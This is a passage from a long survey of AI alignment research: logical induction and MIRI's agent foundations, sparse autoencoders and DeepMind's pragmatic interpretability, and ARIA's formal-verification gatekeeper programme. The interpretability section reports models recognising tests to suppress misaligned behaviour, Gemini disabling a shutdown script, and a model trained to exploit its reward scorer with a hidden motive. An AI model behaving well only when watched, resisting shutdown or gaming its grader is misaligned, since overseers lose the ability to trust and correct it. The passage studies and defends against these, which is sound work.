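The criterion rules out only unlimited profits. If a price swings between 40 and 60 cents forever, a trader can earn 20 cents each time by buying low and selling high, so a logical inductor's prices must eventually settle. But if the price swings a million times and then stops, the trader earns $200,000, which the criterion allows because it is finite.

*Logical Induction* proves that a logical inductor is still a logical inductor if someone replaces its prices on any finite number of days with arbitrary ones, because a trader can make only a finite amount from those days. The definition alone therefore guarantees nothing about what the reasoner believes over any finite period, even the first billion days.

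A particular algorithm could still do well early on, but Garrabrant and colleagues don't claim this for theirs. They say it uses resources inefficiently, has poor bounds on how fast it converges, and has no method for choosing which questions to reason about, and they call it "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter account, adds that the algorithm's belief updates are not very transparent. This lack of transparency is a serious limitation for MIRI, which wanted people to understand why an AI system reasons well.

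Logical induction was progress on a problem from the 2014 list. Before it, nobody could write down a computable method with all these properties. Whether it helps align an AI system depends on the bridge principle about ideal solutions, which the theorems don't test.

### Embedded agency and deconfusion

In 2018 Scott Garrabrant and Abram Demski, both then at MIRI, replaced the list with a single picture in their illustrated series *Embedded Agency*. A real agent is part of the world it acts on, unlike someone playing a video game, who sits outside the game and affects it only through the controls. The real agent has no sharp boundary, is smaller than its environment, must reason about itself, and may have parts that work against one another. The series covers much the same problems as the 2014 agenda but gives more attention to conflict between an agent's parts.

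One of its examples is an agent that knows its own source code and can take either $5 or $10. It looks for proofs of what would follow from each choice. Suppose it proves "if I take the $10, I get nothing" and so takes the $5. The proof is sound, because in logic an "if" statement is true whenever its first half is false, and the agent never takes the $10. Löb's theorem shows that some agents that reason by proof would make this mistake. To prevent it, researchers need a better account of what would happen if an agent did something it won't do. Finding such an account was already one of the 14 problems.

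Nate Soares (2018), in *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions*, described MIRI's broader aim as "deconfusion", which means becoming able to think about a subject without accidentally talking nonsense. His example is infinity. At ten he was puzzled that eight plus infinity is still infinity, as even the best mathematicians of 1700 would have been. By 20 he was not, because later mathematicians such as Georg Cantor had worked out better concepts. Similarly, he was excited about logical induction less for its theorems than because it made people a little less confused about how to assign probabilities to mathematical claims.

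In a reply to Adam Shimi's *Alignment Research = Conceptual Alignment Research + Applied Alignment Research* (2021), Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, denied that deconfusion was a new aim. He wrote that MIRI's researchers tried to sketch how to align an AI, immediately ran into "dumb issues" such as self-reference, and tried to clear them away quickly. He conceded that MIRI had explained this terribly. The chess argument of 2014 supports him, since its point was already that ideal solutions are valuable for the concepts they provide.

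But the standard of success became looser. Sawin and Demski could prove that a proposed solution to a listed problem failed, but nobody can prove that a researcher is still confused. Soares acknowledged that, for the time being, people would have to recognise MIRI's progress mostly through abstract arguments, with little support from demonstrations.

### Is there a simple theory of rationality?

In a 2018 essay, *Realism about rationality*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo questioned whether there was a simple theory to find. He contrasted momentum with evolutionary fitness. Physicists can define momentum exactly and state simple laws about it. Fitness is also a useful concept, but it depends on too many details of an organism and its surroundings for a short equation to capture. Ngo suspected that intelligence is more like fitness. If he is right, looking for the ideal way to reason or decide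 may be a mistake.

Yudkowsky defended foundational work the same year in *The Rocket Alignment Problem*, a dialogue set in a world where people want to reach the Moon but don't have calculus or Newton's mechanics. In it, a mathematician studies how to fire a cannonball so that it circles the Earth forever. Her critic objects that nobody plans to travel by cannonball. She answers that if people can't solve this simple case, they don't understand the problem well enough to aim a rocket.

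The dialogue explains why somebody might study an unrealistic problem, but it doesn't answer Ngo's doubt about whether intelligence has a simple and exact theory. Yudkowsky took his example from mechanics, where such a theory did exist.

Demski replied to Ngo that his work did not depend on there being one true theory of rationality. He was still confused about agency, and thought work on AI safety had little hope while people remained so confused. Bensinger later made a similar argument. He thought researchers who are confused about the basics probably couldn't find a good design for a safe AI, just as somebody who can't see how a machine could play chess is unlikely to design a good chess program. He didn't, however, expect a good design to look like decision theory.

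This defence is more modest than realism and harder to test, because a failure to find a simple theory would not count against it. Critics have also complained that agent foundations never produced a testable prediction about a real system. Logical induction gives some support to each side. Its one short criterion implies ten other desirable properties, which suggests that part of good reasoning has a simple theory. But the theory describes reasoning in the long run, and Ngo's doubts apply most strongly to agents with limited time.

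### Closed doors

Soares's 2018 post also announced that most of MIRI's research would be "nondisclosed-by-default", meaning it would stay inside the institute unless someone specifically decided to release it. He worried that a better understanding of alignment might also help people build dangerous AI sooner, and he could not tell in advance when it would. An insight might resemble interval arithmetic, which tracks rounding errors without making calculations faster, or probability theory, which was central to the discovery of modern machine learning. He also reported that researchers thought more freely when they knew nobody outside would see their ideas.

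MIRI had begun the secret research in 2017. The work involved writing a lot of software, and one of its aims was to find a new foundation for optimization to replace gradient descent, the method used to train neural networks. According to Bensinger, MIRI branched out mainly because its researchers had come to think that advanced AI might arrive before they could finish the older work.

In MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020), Soares wrote that the research begun in 2017 had "largely failed", in that he and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main focus. This judgment did not cover agent foundations, which continued. Soares did not know whether the researchers had carried out the 2017 project badly, the problem was too hard, or the theory was flawed.

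Outsiders could not help him decide because they had not seen the work. MIRI published a verdict but not the research behind it, so others could learn little from the failure except that it had happened. By contrast, when Barnes and Christiano published the flaw they had found in debate, theorists used their account to design repairs.

MIRI's public research did better in those years. It included infra-Bayesianism and Garrabrant's Cartesian frames, a mathematical framework in which the boundary between an agent and its environment depends on how one chooses to divide up a situation. MIRI's researchers kept inventing new formalisms after the agenda widened.

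### What newcomers took from it

In 2015 MIRI tried to attract outsiders by collecting the agenda, six supporting papers and an annotated bibliography under the title *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*. It hoped the open problems would guide people who wanted to start work on alignment. But Soares wrote in 2018 that only an unusual kind of mathematician had been able to speed up this research. He also kept meeting people who had read MIRI's papers and badly misunderstood why it had written them. He partly blamed the papers, because his own academic ones did a poor job of explaining what had confused him.

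Engineers from many backgrounds could contribute to the new research, but only if MIRI hired them. Soares expected secrecy to make it harder to recruit people, get feedback from other scientists, and show donors what they were paying for. He called these drawbacks substantial but thought the gain in speed would outweigh them.

The older work continued to shape what newcomers believed. In a comment under his 2021 essay, Shimi wrote that because of MIRI's work, he and several people he mentored or talked to had thought they needed very advanced mathematics to contribute to alignment. He had come to disagree, since most of the field's big insights had come from less formal thinking. Bensinger agreed that the aim was deconfusion and that formal work was only one way to achieve it. Shimi's evidence is a handful of personal cases, but it suggests that a public list of formal problems can deter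 people as well as guide them.

### After MIRI

At the start of 2024, MIRI announced that policy and communications would probably take priority over research. MIRI now thought alignment researchers were very unlikely to make progress fast enough to prevent human extinction. But politicians and the public had taken the danger more seriously than MIRI expected, and its main goal became an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI.

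One staff member dissented in a footnote, arguing that research was still what MIRI did best. A reader objected that perhaps only 10 to 20 people had ever tried to form original approaches to alignment, and that many of them shared the same basic concepts. The reader pointed out that physicists spent decades looking for the ether because they were all committed to the idea of absolute rest. On this view, MIRI's lack of success is weak evidence that the problem can't be solved in time.

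The agent foundations team, including Garrabrant, left MIRI at the end of June 2024. MIRI explained in its newsletter that Soares and Yudkowsky, who had set up the team, had grown increasingly pessimistic that such work would produce significant results in time. In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*, Demski (2024) wrote that he had been out of a job for just over a month and had not yet found funding. An adviser to the team reported that it had not settled on a leader or a shared agenda.

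Since then, the work has been spread across several groups and individuals. Kosoy's group at CORAL continues the most formal part of it. Others, including Alex Altair and Cole Wyeth in 2025, have posted their research on LessWrong, an online forum where much of the field's discussion takes place. An organisation called Iliad invited applications for a five-day conference on the mathematics of agency at Carnegie Mellon University in March 2026, planned for about 35 people (Udell, Gietelink Oldenziel and colleagues, 2025, *Announcing: Agent Foundations 2026 at CMU*).

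In 2020 MIRI considered becoming a home for many different approaches to alignment. Sequent, a new non-profit, is now attempting something similar, though not only for agent foundations. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 461*, reports that researchers from the UK AI Security Institute and the alignment theory group Timaeus formed it to pursue a portfolio of neglected research bets.

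## Sparse autoencoders: a mathematical picture of networks dropped after comparison tests

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out how trained neural networks produce their outputs, so they have always had real systems on which to test their ideas, which agent foundations lacked. In 2023 and 2024 many of them adopted one mathematical picture of what a network contains, along with a tool based on it, the sparse autoencoder (SAE). In 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave SAEs lower priority after comparing them with much simpler methods.

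### Sparse sums of directions

A language model turns text into activations, which are long lists of numbers that its neurons produce. Many neurons respond to several unrelated concepts. A common explanation, called superposition, is that each concept corresponds to a direction, meaning a fixed pattern across many neurons, and that the network has more directions than neurons. An activation would then be a weighted sum of directions. The sum would be sparse because any one text involves only a few of the concepts the network represents.

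Without sparsity, nobody could work backwards from the sum to the concepts. Suppose a layer has two neurons and represents three concepts by the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). The activation (1, 0) could mean that only the first concept is present, with strength 1. It could equally mean that all three are present, with strengths 2, 1 and 1, which also add up to (1, 0). The first reading is better only if few concepts tend to be present at once.

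An SAE is a small network that learns the directions from a large collection of activations. Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI set out the basic version in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*:

*z* = ReLU(W_enc(*x* − b_pre) + b_enc)

*x̂* = W_dec *z* + b_pre

Here *x* is an activation, a list of *d* numbers. The encoder, in the first line, converts it into *z*, a list of *n* numbers called latents, where *n* is usually much larger than *d*. W_enc is an *n* × *d* matrix of weights, b_enc is a list of *n* offsets, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The decoder, in the second line, tries to rebuild the activation from the latents. Each column of the *d* × *n* matrix W_dec is one of the learned directions, and b_pre is a list of *d* offsets that the encoder subtracts and the decoder adds back. The result, *x̂*, is the reconstruction. Training adjusts all the weights and offsets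 to minimise

L = ‖*x* − *x̂*‖₂² + λ‖*z*‖₁

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is a sparsity penalty, the sum of the sizes of all the latents multiplied by λ, which researchers set according to how much sparsity matters. In the example, both readings give a perfect reconstruction, but the penalty is λ for the first and 4λ for the second. The penalty also makes the SAE understate how strongly a concept is present, since the loss is lowest at a strength of 1 − λ/2 instead of 1. Some later designs avoid this by keeping only the *k* largest latents.

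In October 2023, Anthropic's *Towards monosemanticity* reported splitting a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features. By mid-2024, Anthropic had trained a sparse autoencoder with 34 million latents.

### What counts as a feature

The loss rewards accurate and sparse reconstruction but has no term for meaning. Researchers hoped that each latent would nevertheless stand for something a person could understand. Some proposed listing all of a model's features and checking whether any were dangerous. In this plan, a feature is a direction that is rarely active and makes sense on its own. Researchers were using this definition before anyone knew whether networks consist of such features. The plan also requires more than ARC does, since the explanations ARC looks for don't have to be understandable to humans.

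Lewis Smith of DeepMind's team examined the assumption in August 2024 in *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong*. He thought there was good evidence that networks represent many features as directions, but much less evidence that they represent nearly all features this way. A program may use a counter to track how many times it has repeated a step. A network could have a direction for such a counter, but nobody could understand that direction by looking at the texts that activate it. Knowledge may also be spread over many small computations, as when a chess player moves knights correctly without consulting a rule.

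Adding latents would not necessarily help. If a network represents coloured shapes with three directions for colours and three for shapes, a large enough SAE could learn nine latents, one for each combination, and miss that the network represents colour and shape separately. Smith thought SAEs could be useful even if the strong hypothesis was false. But the plan to list every feature did need it, and he warned that much of the field's talent was now doing work that depended on an assumption few people had stated.

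### The harmful-intent test

The following year, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues looked for a task that mattered for reasons unrelated to interpretability, and chose detecting whether a user was asking a chat model for something harmful. The simple baseline was a linear probe, which multiplies each number in an activation by a learned weight and adds up the results to get a score. Researchers train it on examples labelled harmful or harmless. An SAE probe uses the SAE's latents instead of the raw activation, ideally only one or a few of them.

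The team trained both kinds of probe on 4,046 prompts. Some harmful prompts included jailbreaks, which are instructions meant to get round a model's safety training. Some harmless ones quoted a harmful request but only asked how many words it contained. The team also tested the probes out of distribution on 3,850 more prompts, with datasets, jailbreaks and harmless framings of harmful requests that were not in the training data. The researchers expected the SAE probes to do better there, because a probe that relied on a few meaningful concepts should be less likely to learn accidental patterns.

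The linear probe instead generalized better than the SAE probes. It scored 1.0 on familiar kinds of prompt and above 0.999 on new ones. The score is the chance that a probe ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one. Probes that used a single SAE latent could not fit the training data, and those that used about 20 did well on familiar prompts but distinctly worse on new ones. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap. A linear probe trained on the SAEs' reconstructions scored about 0.002 lower on familiar prompts and up to 0.048 lower on new ones, which shows that the SAEs were also losing relevant information.

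This counted against a bridge principle, the claim that sparse features would make detectors more robust, but it did not show that the sparse picture of networks was false. Perhaps "harmful intent" isn't a simple combination of the model's own concepts, or it is and the SAEs had learned those concepts badly. Smith and colleagues also became unsure whether even a perfect SAE should have outperformed the linear probes. The SAEs had also been useful in preparing those probes, because they revealed that only the harmless training prompts contained questions. The team removed this difference before training the probes, which might otherwise have relied on it.

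Other groups got similar results. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found that simple methods could match SAEs across a range of probing tasks. In *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, they recall being "initially tricked by promising results" that disappeared whenever they found a stronger baseline. *AxBench* (2025) compared ways of steering a model towards a given topic and found that SAEs did worse than simple baselines.

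DeepMind's team stopped most of its work on improving SAEs but kept them as one tool among several. It changed direction because so few studies had found a task on which SAEs beat a good baseline, and such tasks should not have been hard to find if SAEs were a great advance. The team did not think its own experiment was enough to justify the change. It speculated that the field had invested too much in SAEs.

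### The pragmatic programme

In late 2025 the team, led by Neel Nanda, turned this lesson into a general policy. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* drops the goal of completely reverse-engineering networks. It advises researchers to choose a problem that matters for making advanced AI safe, which the team calls a North Star, and a proxy task on current models that measures progress towards it. They should try the simplest methods first, such as prompting the model or reading its written reasoning, and develop something more complex only if these fail. Researchers who prefer to explore freely should set a time limit, often about two weeks, and then show that what they found helps with some task.

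In the team's main example, Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 for misaligned behaviour and found that the rate had fallen to 0%, partly because the model had become good at recognising tests. Researchers then edited its activations by subtracting a direction associated with being tested, much as Turner's group had done with the cheese in the maze, and the rate rose to about 8%. SAEs did no better than this simple subtraction. In another case, DeepMind's researchers wanted to know why Gemini sometimes disabled a script that would shut it down. They read its reasoning and found that it was confused about whether finishing its task took priority over shutdown. When they told it that shutdown took priority, it always complied.

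The team regrets spending much of 2024 comparing SAE designs by their reconstruction error at a given level of sparsity. Nobody knew what a slightly lower error meant for understanding a model. The measure came from the formalism, so the team could not use progress on it to judge whether the formalism was right.

The new policy rules out some ways of working, such as reducing reconstruction error for its own sake or repeatedly extending a fruitless exploration. But almost no experimental result would count against it, because it includes no claim about what networks contain. If a method fails, researchers switch to another, and if a proxy stops tracking its North Star, they replace the proxy. After a period of exploration, they may choose a proxy that suits what they found. The programme as a whole is therefore harder to refute than the old agenda was, although individual projects are easier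 to refute.

Judging methods by proxy tasks could still fail. For example, a lie detector might pass its proxy task by learning to catch only models that think "I should lie now", and so miss real deception. The team gives this example and tells researchers to keep looking for such gaps. The approach also assumes that the first dangerous systems will resemble current language models. If they don't, researchers may learn little from a method that wins today.

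*The pragmatic interpretability trap*, a criticism from 2026, argues that if methods survive only by beating baselines, the field will keep the ones that do, whether or not they help anyone understand a model. A reader of DeepMind's announcement pointed out that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world. The DeepMind team concedes that undirected research may produce the biggest breakthroughs and wants some of the field to continue with it, but thinks curiosity already draws too many researchers to it.

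### In defence of full understanding

Leo Gao's reply, *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, compares experiments on a model's behaviour to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time, which is slow and often misleading. Someone who could see the whole computation would notice wrong assumptions at once. Gao also thinks researchers who know why a safety method works are more likely to foresee when it will stop working.

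Gao argues that progress towards full understanding is measurable. In 2022 researchers explained one simple behaviour with a circuit of more than two dozen attention heads, which had 64 channels each and over 1,500 in total. Gao and his colleagues can now explain behaviours of similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. But this requires training new models with very few connections, and they have yet to extend the method to ordinary models. Gao acknowledges that every existing technique scores zero on the strictest tests of understanding he can think of.

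One critic replied that the goal is unattainable, because being certain of any answer about a model would require ruling out hidden structure everywhere in it, which is too much detail for anyone to hold. If Gao would settle for more reliable answers, the critic saw little difference between his aim and the pragmatic one. Another reader defended Gao, arguing that developers who train a model against a warning signal may teach it to hide the signal, while a deeper understanding might let them fix the cause.

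Gao's own method makes the connections sparse, and he is not defending the sparse-directions assumption. He lists several rival approaches that he would also like people to pursue. He is committed to the goal of full understanding but only loosely to any formalism.

Anthropic has kept part of the formalism. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) still train a system to compress an activation and rebuild it, but the compressed form is a paragraph of English. One copy of the model describes the activation, another reconstructs it from the description, and training minimises the squared error between the original and the reconstruction. The method does not require concepts to be directions or to come from a fixed list.

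The researchers tested the method on a model that colleagues had trained to exploit known flaws in the system that scored its answers, for instance by adding chocolate to recipes. An AI agent had to discover this hidden motive. SAEs revealed the chocolate habit but not what connected it to the model's other habits, and they did not reliably help the agent. Agents that used the new method's verbal descriptions could find the motive even without seeing the training data. The comparison favoured the new method somewhat, because it started from copies of the model under investigation, which already contained information about the flaws. The descriptions also contain invented details, so the researchers trust recurring themes more than particular claims. Anthropic still uses SAEs, and its June *Circuits Updates* (2026) calls them a valuable tool.

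### Were the tests too narrow?

*Position* (Peng, Movva and colleagues) argues that the negative results came from tasks where researchers already knew which concept they wanted, and that SAEs should be most useful when nobody knows what to look for. DeepMind's experience fits this, since its SAEs failed to detect harmful intent but found an unsuspected flaw in the data. *A Pragmatic Vision* also recommends SAEs for discovery. But Kantamneni and colleagues found similar flaws with simpler methods, and SAEs did not reliably help in Anthropic's search for a hidden motive, which was also a discovery task.

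Even the results on known concepts are in dispute. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) repeated the AxBench steering test with better feature labels, which came from matching features to the tags people had put on forum posts. It also tuned the steering strength for each feature. SAEs then came close to a standard fine-tuning method but still did worse than prompting the model. However, Jørgensen and Hansen kept only the 50 best matches in each set. Their result shows that some features steer well, but someone who wants to steer towards a particular concept may not find a feature for it.

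*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) reviews 138 studies and traces much of the disagreement to four questions that people conflate: whether an SAE recovers the true features, whether it produces features that people understand, whether it identifies what the network uses, and whether it helps with a task. Success on one doesn't imply success on another. For example, editing a feature can change a model's answer through a route that the model never normally uses.

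Artificial data offers the easiest way to check whether SAEs find true features, because researchers already know what those features are. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) found that SAEs recovered only 9% of the true features. But this share depends heavily on the set-up. In another experiment that Lamsiyah and colleagues describe, it fell from 98.4% to 23.4% when the SAE could use 50 latents per input instead of 20.

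The strongest recent evidence for the sparse picture comes from Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. They assume that activations are sparse sums of a fixed set of directions, and prove that an SAE too small to learn them all should still find the most common ones. Larger SAEs should therefore keep many features of smaller ones, and SAEs trained on different texts should share features. A broad feature that splits into narrower ones as the SAE grows should also return when the SAE grows further. This last prediction was surprising because many researchers had taken the splitting as a sign that no fixed set exists.

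All three predictions held. About 70% of the features in SAEs with roughly 4,000 latents had matches in every larger SAE, up to 131,072 latents. Pairs of SAEs trained on different texts shared between 26% and 59% of their features, compared with at most 15% for an older method of finding directions. Some broad features did disappear and come back.

Lakatos would call this progressive. But "many features" is a vague prediction, and Peng and colleagues did not say how small a share would have refuted it. The theory also requires roughly the right level of sparsity, so its defenders could blame a later failed test on the wrong sparsity. The experiments used two models that convert text into vectors, not chat models. The results are evidence that SAEs find something stable, but they don't address DeepMind's complaint that simpler tools work better on the tasks that matter.

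### A common object for hundreds of researchers

Mechanistic interpretability grew from a handful of researchers to hundreds in about five years, according to Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda in 2025. SAEs were only part of the reason, but they made the field easy to join. The formula for an SAE fits on two lines, and DeepMind published ready-made SAEs for its open Gemma models. Jørgensen and Hansen, at the Technical University of Denmark, used these SAEs to challenge a published result, and the whole experiment took less than a day on one server for most of the forums they studied. People can also inspect features in a web browser on the shared platform Neuronpedia, without training anything.

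The same convenience concentrated researchers' effort on SAEs. A newcomer could invent a new kind of SAE, lower the reconstruction error and publish, without checking whether the latents matched what a network uses. Smith had warned about this in 2024, months before his team's tests. Adrià Garriga-Alonso thinks the field then overcorrected. He writes in *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising* that people told him SAEs don't work and that he should study something else.

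But using much the same SAEs also made the assumption easier to test. Several groups could compare them with baselines on probing, steering and making models forget facts, and the combined results made a stronger case than any single experiment could. Infra-Bayesianism has never had so many independent tests. The shared tools have also outlasted the excitement about SAEs. In 2026, Neuronpedia added Anthropic's verbal descriptions of activations, 8.6 million individual neurons (the units that SAEs were supposed to replace), and more than 36,000 attention heads from 37 models (Neuronpedia, 2026).

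## Safeguarded AI: a formal verification programme that changed its aim

Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave up a mathematical picture of networks but still works on making AI safe. Safeguarded AI, a programme of the UK research funder ARIA (the Advanced Research and Invention Agency), has instead kept its mathematical method, formal verification, and changed what it uses the method for.

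Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system meets a stated requirement, called a specification. Testing a sorting program on a thousand lists checks only those lists, whereas a proof covers every list the program could receive. But the proof shows only that the program meets the specification. If the specification requires only that the output be in ascending order, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. The specification must also require that the output contain exactly the items in the input.

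The method also works for machines that software controls, as long as somebody writes down how the machine behaves. Suppose a controller keeps a medicine store near a target temperature, and *x* is the number of degrees by which the store is off target. An engineer models the controller's effect over each hour as

*x*_(t+1) = *x*_t / 2

The specification is that the store must never be more than 10 degrees off. To prove that this holds, the engineer uses *V* = *x*². Every hour *V* falls to a quarter of its previous value, so if it starts at 100 or less, it never rises above 100, and *x* stays within 10 degrees of zero. This argument covers every permitted starting temperature and every future hour. *V* is a simple Lyapunov function, which is a kind of certificate. Certificates can be hard to find but are much easier to check.

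### What engineers have verified so far

The best-known verified program is seL4, a microkernel, which is the small core of an operating system that controls which programs can use which parts of a computer. Gerwin Klein and colleagues published a proof of its correctness in 2009. Proofcraft (2026), a company where Klein is chief scientist, announced in August that it had completed the security proofs for AArch64, a widely used processor design. It had already proved that the code does what its specification says (2024) and that one program can't alter another's data without permission (2025). The new proof shows that a program can't learn information without permission either. All three proofs rely on a published list of assumptions. They took more than two years to appear, though they cover only one processor design and the team already knew the kernel well.

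HACMS, a programme of the American defence research agency DARPA, tested verified software against attackers. ARIA reports that components such as seL4 held up under sustained attack on real machines, including a helicopter with people on board. ARIA is not a neutral judge of HACMS, since Kathleen Fisher, who led HACMS, is now ARIA's chief executive. But ARIA concedes that the work needed for a proof has historically grown steeply with the size of the system.

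### A world model, a specification and a verifier

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) proposed extending such guarantees to AI systems that act in the world. David Dalrymple, known as "davidad", was then directing ARIA's programme, and his co-authors included the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell.

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing alone can't show that a dangerous system is safe enough. If a self-driving car covers a million miles without trouble, its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles, but only while conditions stay the same. Other drivers may become more aggressive around such cars once they get used to them. An AI system might also recognise a test and behave well only during the test. They compare AI with bridge building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade. Better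 theory later cut the failure rate to less than 0.4% per decade.

Their design has three parts. The world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect the world, as the equation does for the medicine store. The safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. The verifier produces a guarantee that the AI's behaviour meets the specification according to the world model, either as a proof or as a limit on the probability of failure. Nobody has to understand how the AI works inside, provided that its outputs reach the world only after the verifier approves them.

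Each part can be more or less rigorous, and Dalrymple and colleagues rank the options.

| Part | A low level | A middle level | The top level |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model (0–5) | 1: a black-box simulator that learned from data | 3: causal models that human experts have fully audited | 5: no model, because the specification must hold in every possible world |
| Safety specification (0–7) | 1: human judges follow their intuitions | 3: hand-written rules for a few limited properties | 7: everything people might want, in all contexts |
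| Verifier (0–10) | 2: a standard set of tests | 7: a targeted search that would cover every input if it ran forever | 10: a proof short enough for people to read and check |

For strong guarantees, they ask for a verifier at level 8 or above. At level 8, a search that stops after a finite time also reports how much it left unchecked. At level 9, the verifier gives an upper bound on the true probability of failure, relative to the world model.

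Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that any model of human behaviour could be both accurate and easy to understand. They suggest listing a set of possible behaviours and requiring the verifier to check every one. This is close to Kosoy's use of credal sets, which has the same drawback, and they cite her work. If the model allows every pedestrian to step into the road at any moment, the verifier can approve a car only if it stays parked. A smaller set would allow the car to move but might leave out something a pedestrian actually does.

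The problem is worse when the AI is good at influencing people. A reader of Nora Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* asked how anyone could write down a set of possible human reactions that was sure to include the real ones. Ammann is one of Dalrymple's co-authors and now directs ARIA's programme.

### The gatekeeper plan

ARIA backed Safeguarded AI with £59 million. The programme was to use advanced AI to build a "gatekeeper" (ARIA, 2024) that would keep other AI agents within agreed limits for one job, such as balancing an electricity grid or planning clinical trials. For a grid, the operators would agree on a model of the grid and an acceptable risk of blackouts. An AI could then propose ways of running it, and the gatekeeper would let through only those that came with a valid guarantee.

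The work fell into three technical areas, which ARIA called scaffolding, machine learning and real-world applications. The scaffolding was the languages and software for writing world models and specifications and checking proofs. The machine-learning work would train AI to help experts write the world models and to produce systems that a verifier could check. The applications would show that the result was worth paying for.

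Dalrymple also hoped that if gatekeepers worked in valuable, safety-critical uses, governments and companies might agree that nobody should deploy powerful AI without one. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* compares such an agreement to nuclear treaties, which countries could ratify partly because each could check that the others were complying. Rivals who didn't trust each other could likewise check the same proof.

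The programme lowered its standard of proof early. ARIA's August 2024 revision, *Safeguarded AI V1.2*, opened the machine-learning strand to methods at verifier levels 7 to 9. Level 7 is below the line that Dalrymple and colleagues had drawn for strong guarantees three months before. A level 7 method would find every failure if it ran forever, but when it stops, it gives no definite bound on how many it has missed, a weakness that logical induction largely shares.

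### A proof about an equation

The proof about the medicine store is about an equation, so it remains valid even if the equation stops describing the store. For example, if a fan breaks and the error starts to grow by 10% an hour, a store that is 5 degrees off target will be more than 10 degrees off after eight hours.

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, based a critique of guaranteed safe AI on this gap. For example, engineers of the spacecraft that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021 used a verification tool to guarantee that the onboard software would not fail because of its own bugs. They proved nothing about the landing, or about what would happen if a transistor failed. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and Dickson cites an analysis that attributes roughly 20% of the risk to software. On those figures, about 40% of missions would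 still fail even with perfect software.

Dickson thinks the most serious threats from AI are much harder to model than a landing. He argues that researchers would have to simulate a DNA sequence's effects on a human body over several years to guarantee that it is harmless. A leading simulation from 2022 covered 20 minutes of one very simple cell's life, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. The simulation would also need data on the body's initial state, and a long project at Google had mapped only a millionth of a human brain. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds said that such proposals would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

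One reader accused Dickson of attacking a proposal that nobody had made. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* suggests DNA synthesisers that provably can't make certain pathogens, which might only require checking sequences against a list. But the paper also gives a more ambitious example, a system that would assess whether the risk from any given sequence stays below a set limit, using a model of how molecular structure relates to disease. The list check looks feasible, but it would miss new pathogens.

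Dickson also overstated what advocates were promising. He wrote that most of them expected proofs that complex AI systems in the physical world would fail 0% of the time. Agustín Martínez Suñé, who has since joined ARIA's programme team, replied that a specification can itself allow a small probability of harm; the aim is a failure rate that people can quantify.

Dalrymple and colleagues had anticipated the broader objection and gave three replies. First, they noted that a world model can include uncertainty about itself, which then weakens the guarantee by the right amount. Second, they argued that an AI can be seriously dangerous only if it can reliably carry out complicated plans, which requires that accurate world models be possible. Third, they argued that every method of making AI safe relies on assumptions about the world, and a formal model at least makes them explicit.

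The last reply is right, and it is a good reason to write the assumptions down even if the proof is weak. The argument from dangerous AI is less convincing. An attacker needs a model accurate enough to find one plan that works, while a verifier needs one accurate enough to rule out every such plan. The attacker's model can also be a neural network that nobody understands, whereas people have to be able to check the verifier's. The reply about uncertainty is correct, but the correction can be so large that the guarantee is useless.

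### How much a wrong model costs

Suppose a proof limits the probability of a disaster to one in a million if the world model is right. The engineers think there is a 1% chance that the model is wrong in some way that matters, and that the probability of a disaster would then be 10%. The total risk is

0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.01 × 0.1 ≈ 0.001

or about one in a thousand. Almost all of it comes from the possibility that the model is wrong. If the engineers improved the proof until its limit was one in a billion, the total would still be about one in a thousand. To reduce the risk from a wrong model to one in a million, they would have to be 99.999% sure that the model was right.

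A footnote in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* makes a similar calculation. If the world model has a chance of at most ε of being wrong at each step, and the proof covers *n* steps, the probability that the system meets its specification is at least (1 − ε)^*n*. When ε is one in a thousand, this lower bound is 99% for 10 steps but only 37% for 1,000. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore suggest that operators could approve a system for a limited time, and shut it down or switch it to a safe mode unless the verifier approves it again. They also recommend monitoring the system for signs that the world model is wrong, with a trustworthy backup ready to take over.

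Another reader of Ammann's reply to critics called monitoring an excellent idea but thought it would be pointless for anyone who really had a guarantee. The calculation suggests that monitoring would still help. If a monitor caught nine out of ten model failures in time, the total risk would fall to about one in ten thousand, while no improvement to the proof could noticeably reduce it. But critics can also use these numbers, because the 1% is somebody's judgement and no proof supports it. People can also be overconfident about a model of a grid, its customers and the weather in far more ways than about a model of a processor.

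### ARIA cancels the machine-learning strand

ARIA had paid a handful of teams to spend three and a half months developing proposals for the machine-learning strand. In the next phase, it planned to give one organisation an £18 million grant to run the whole strand. Applications were due by 1 October 2025.

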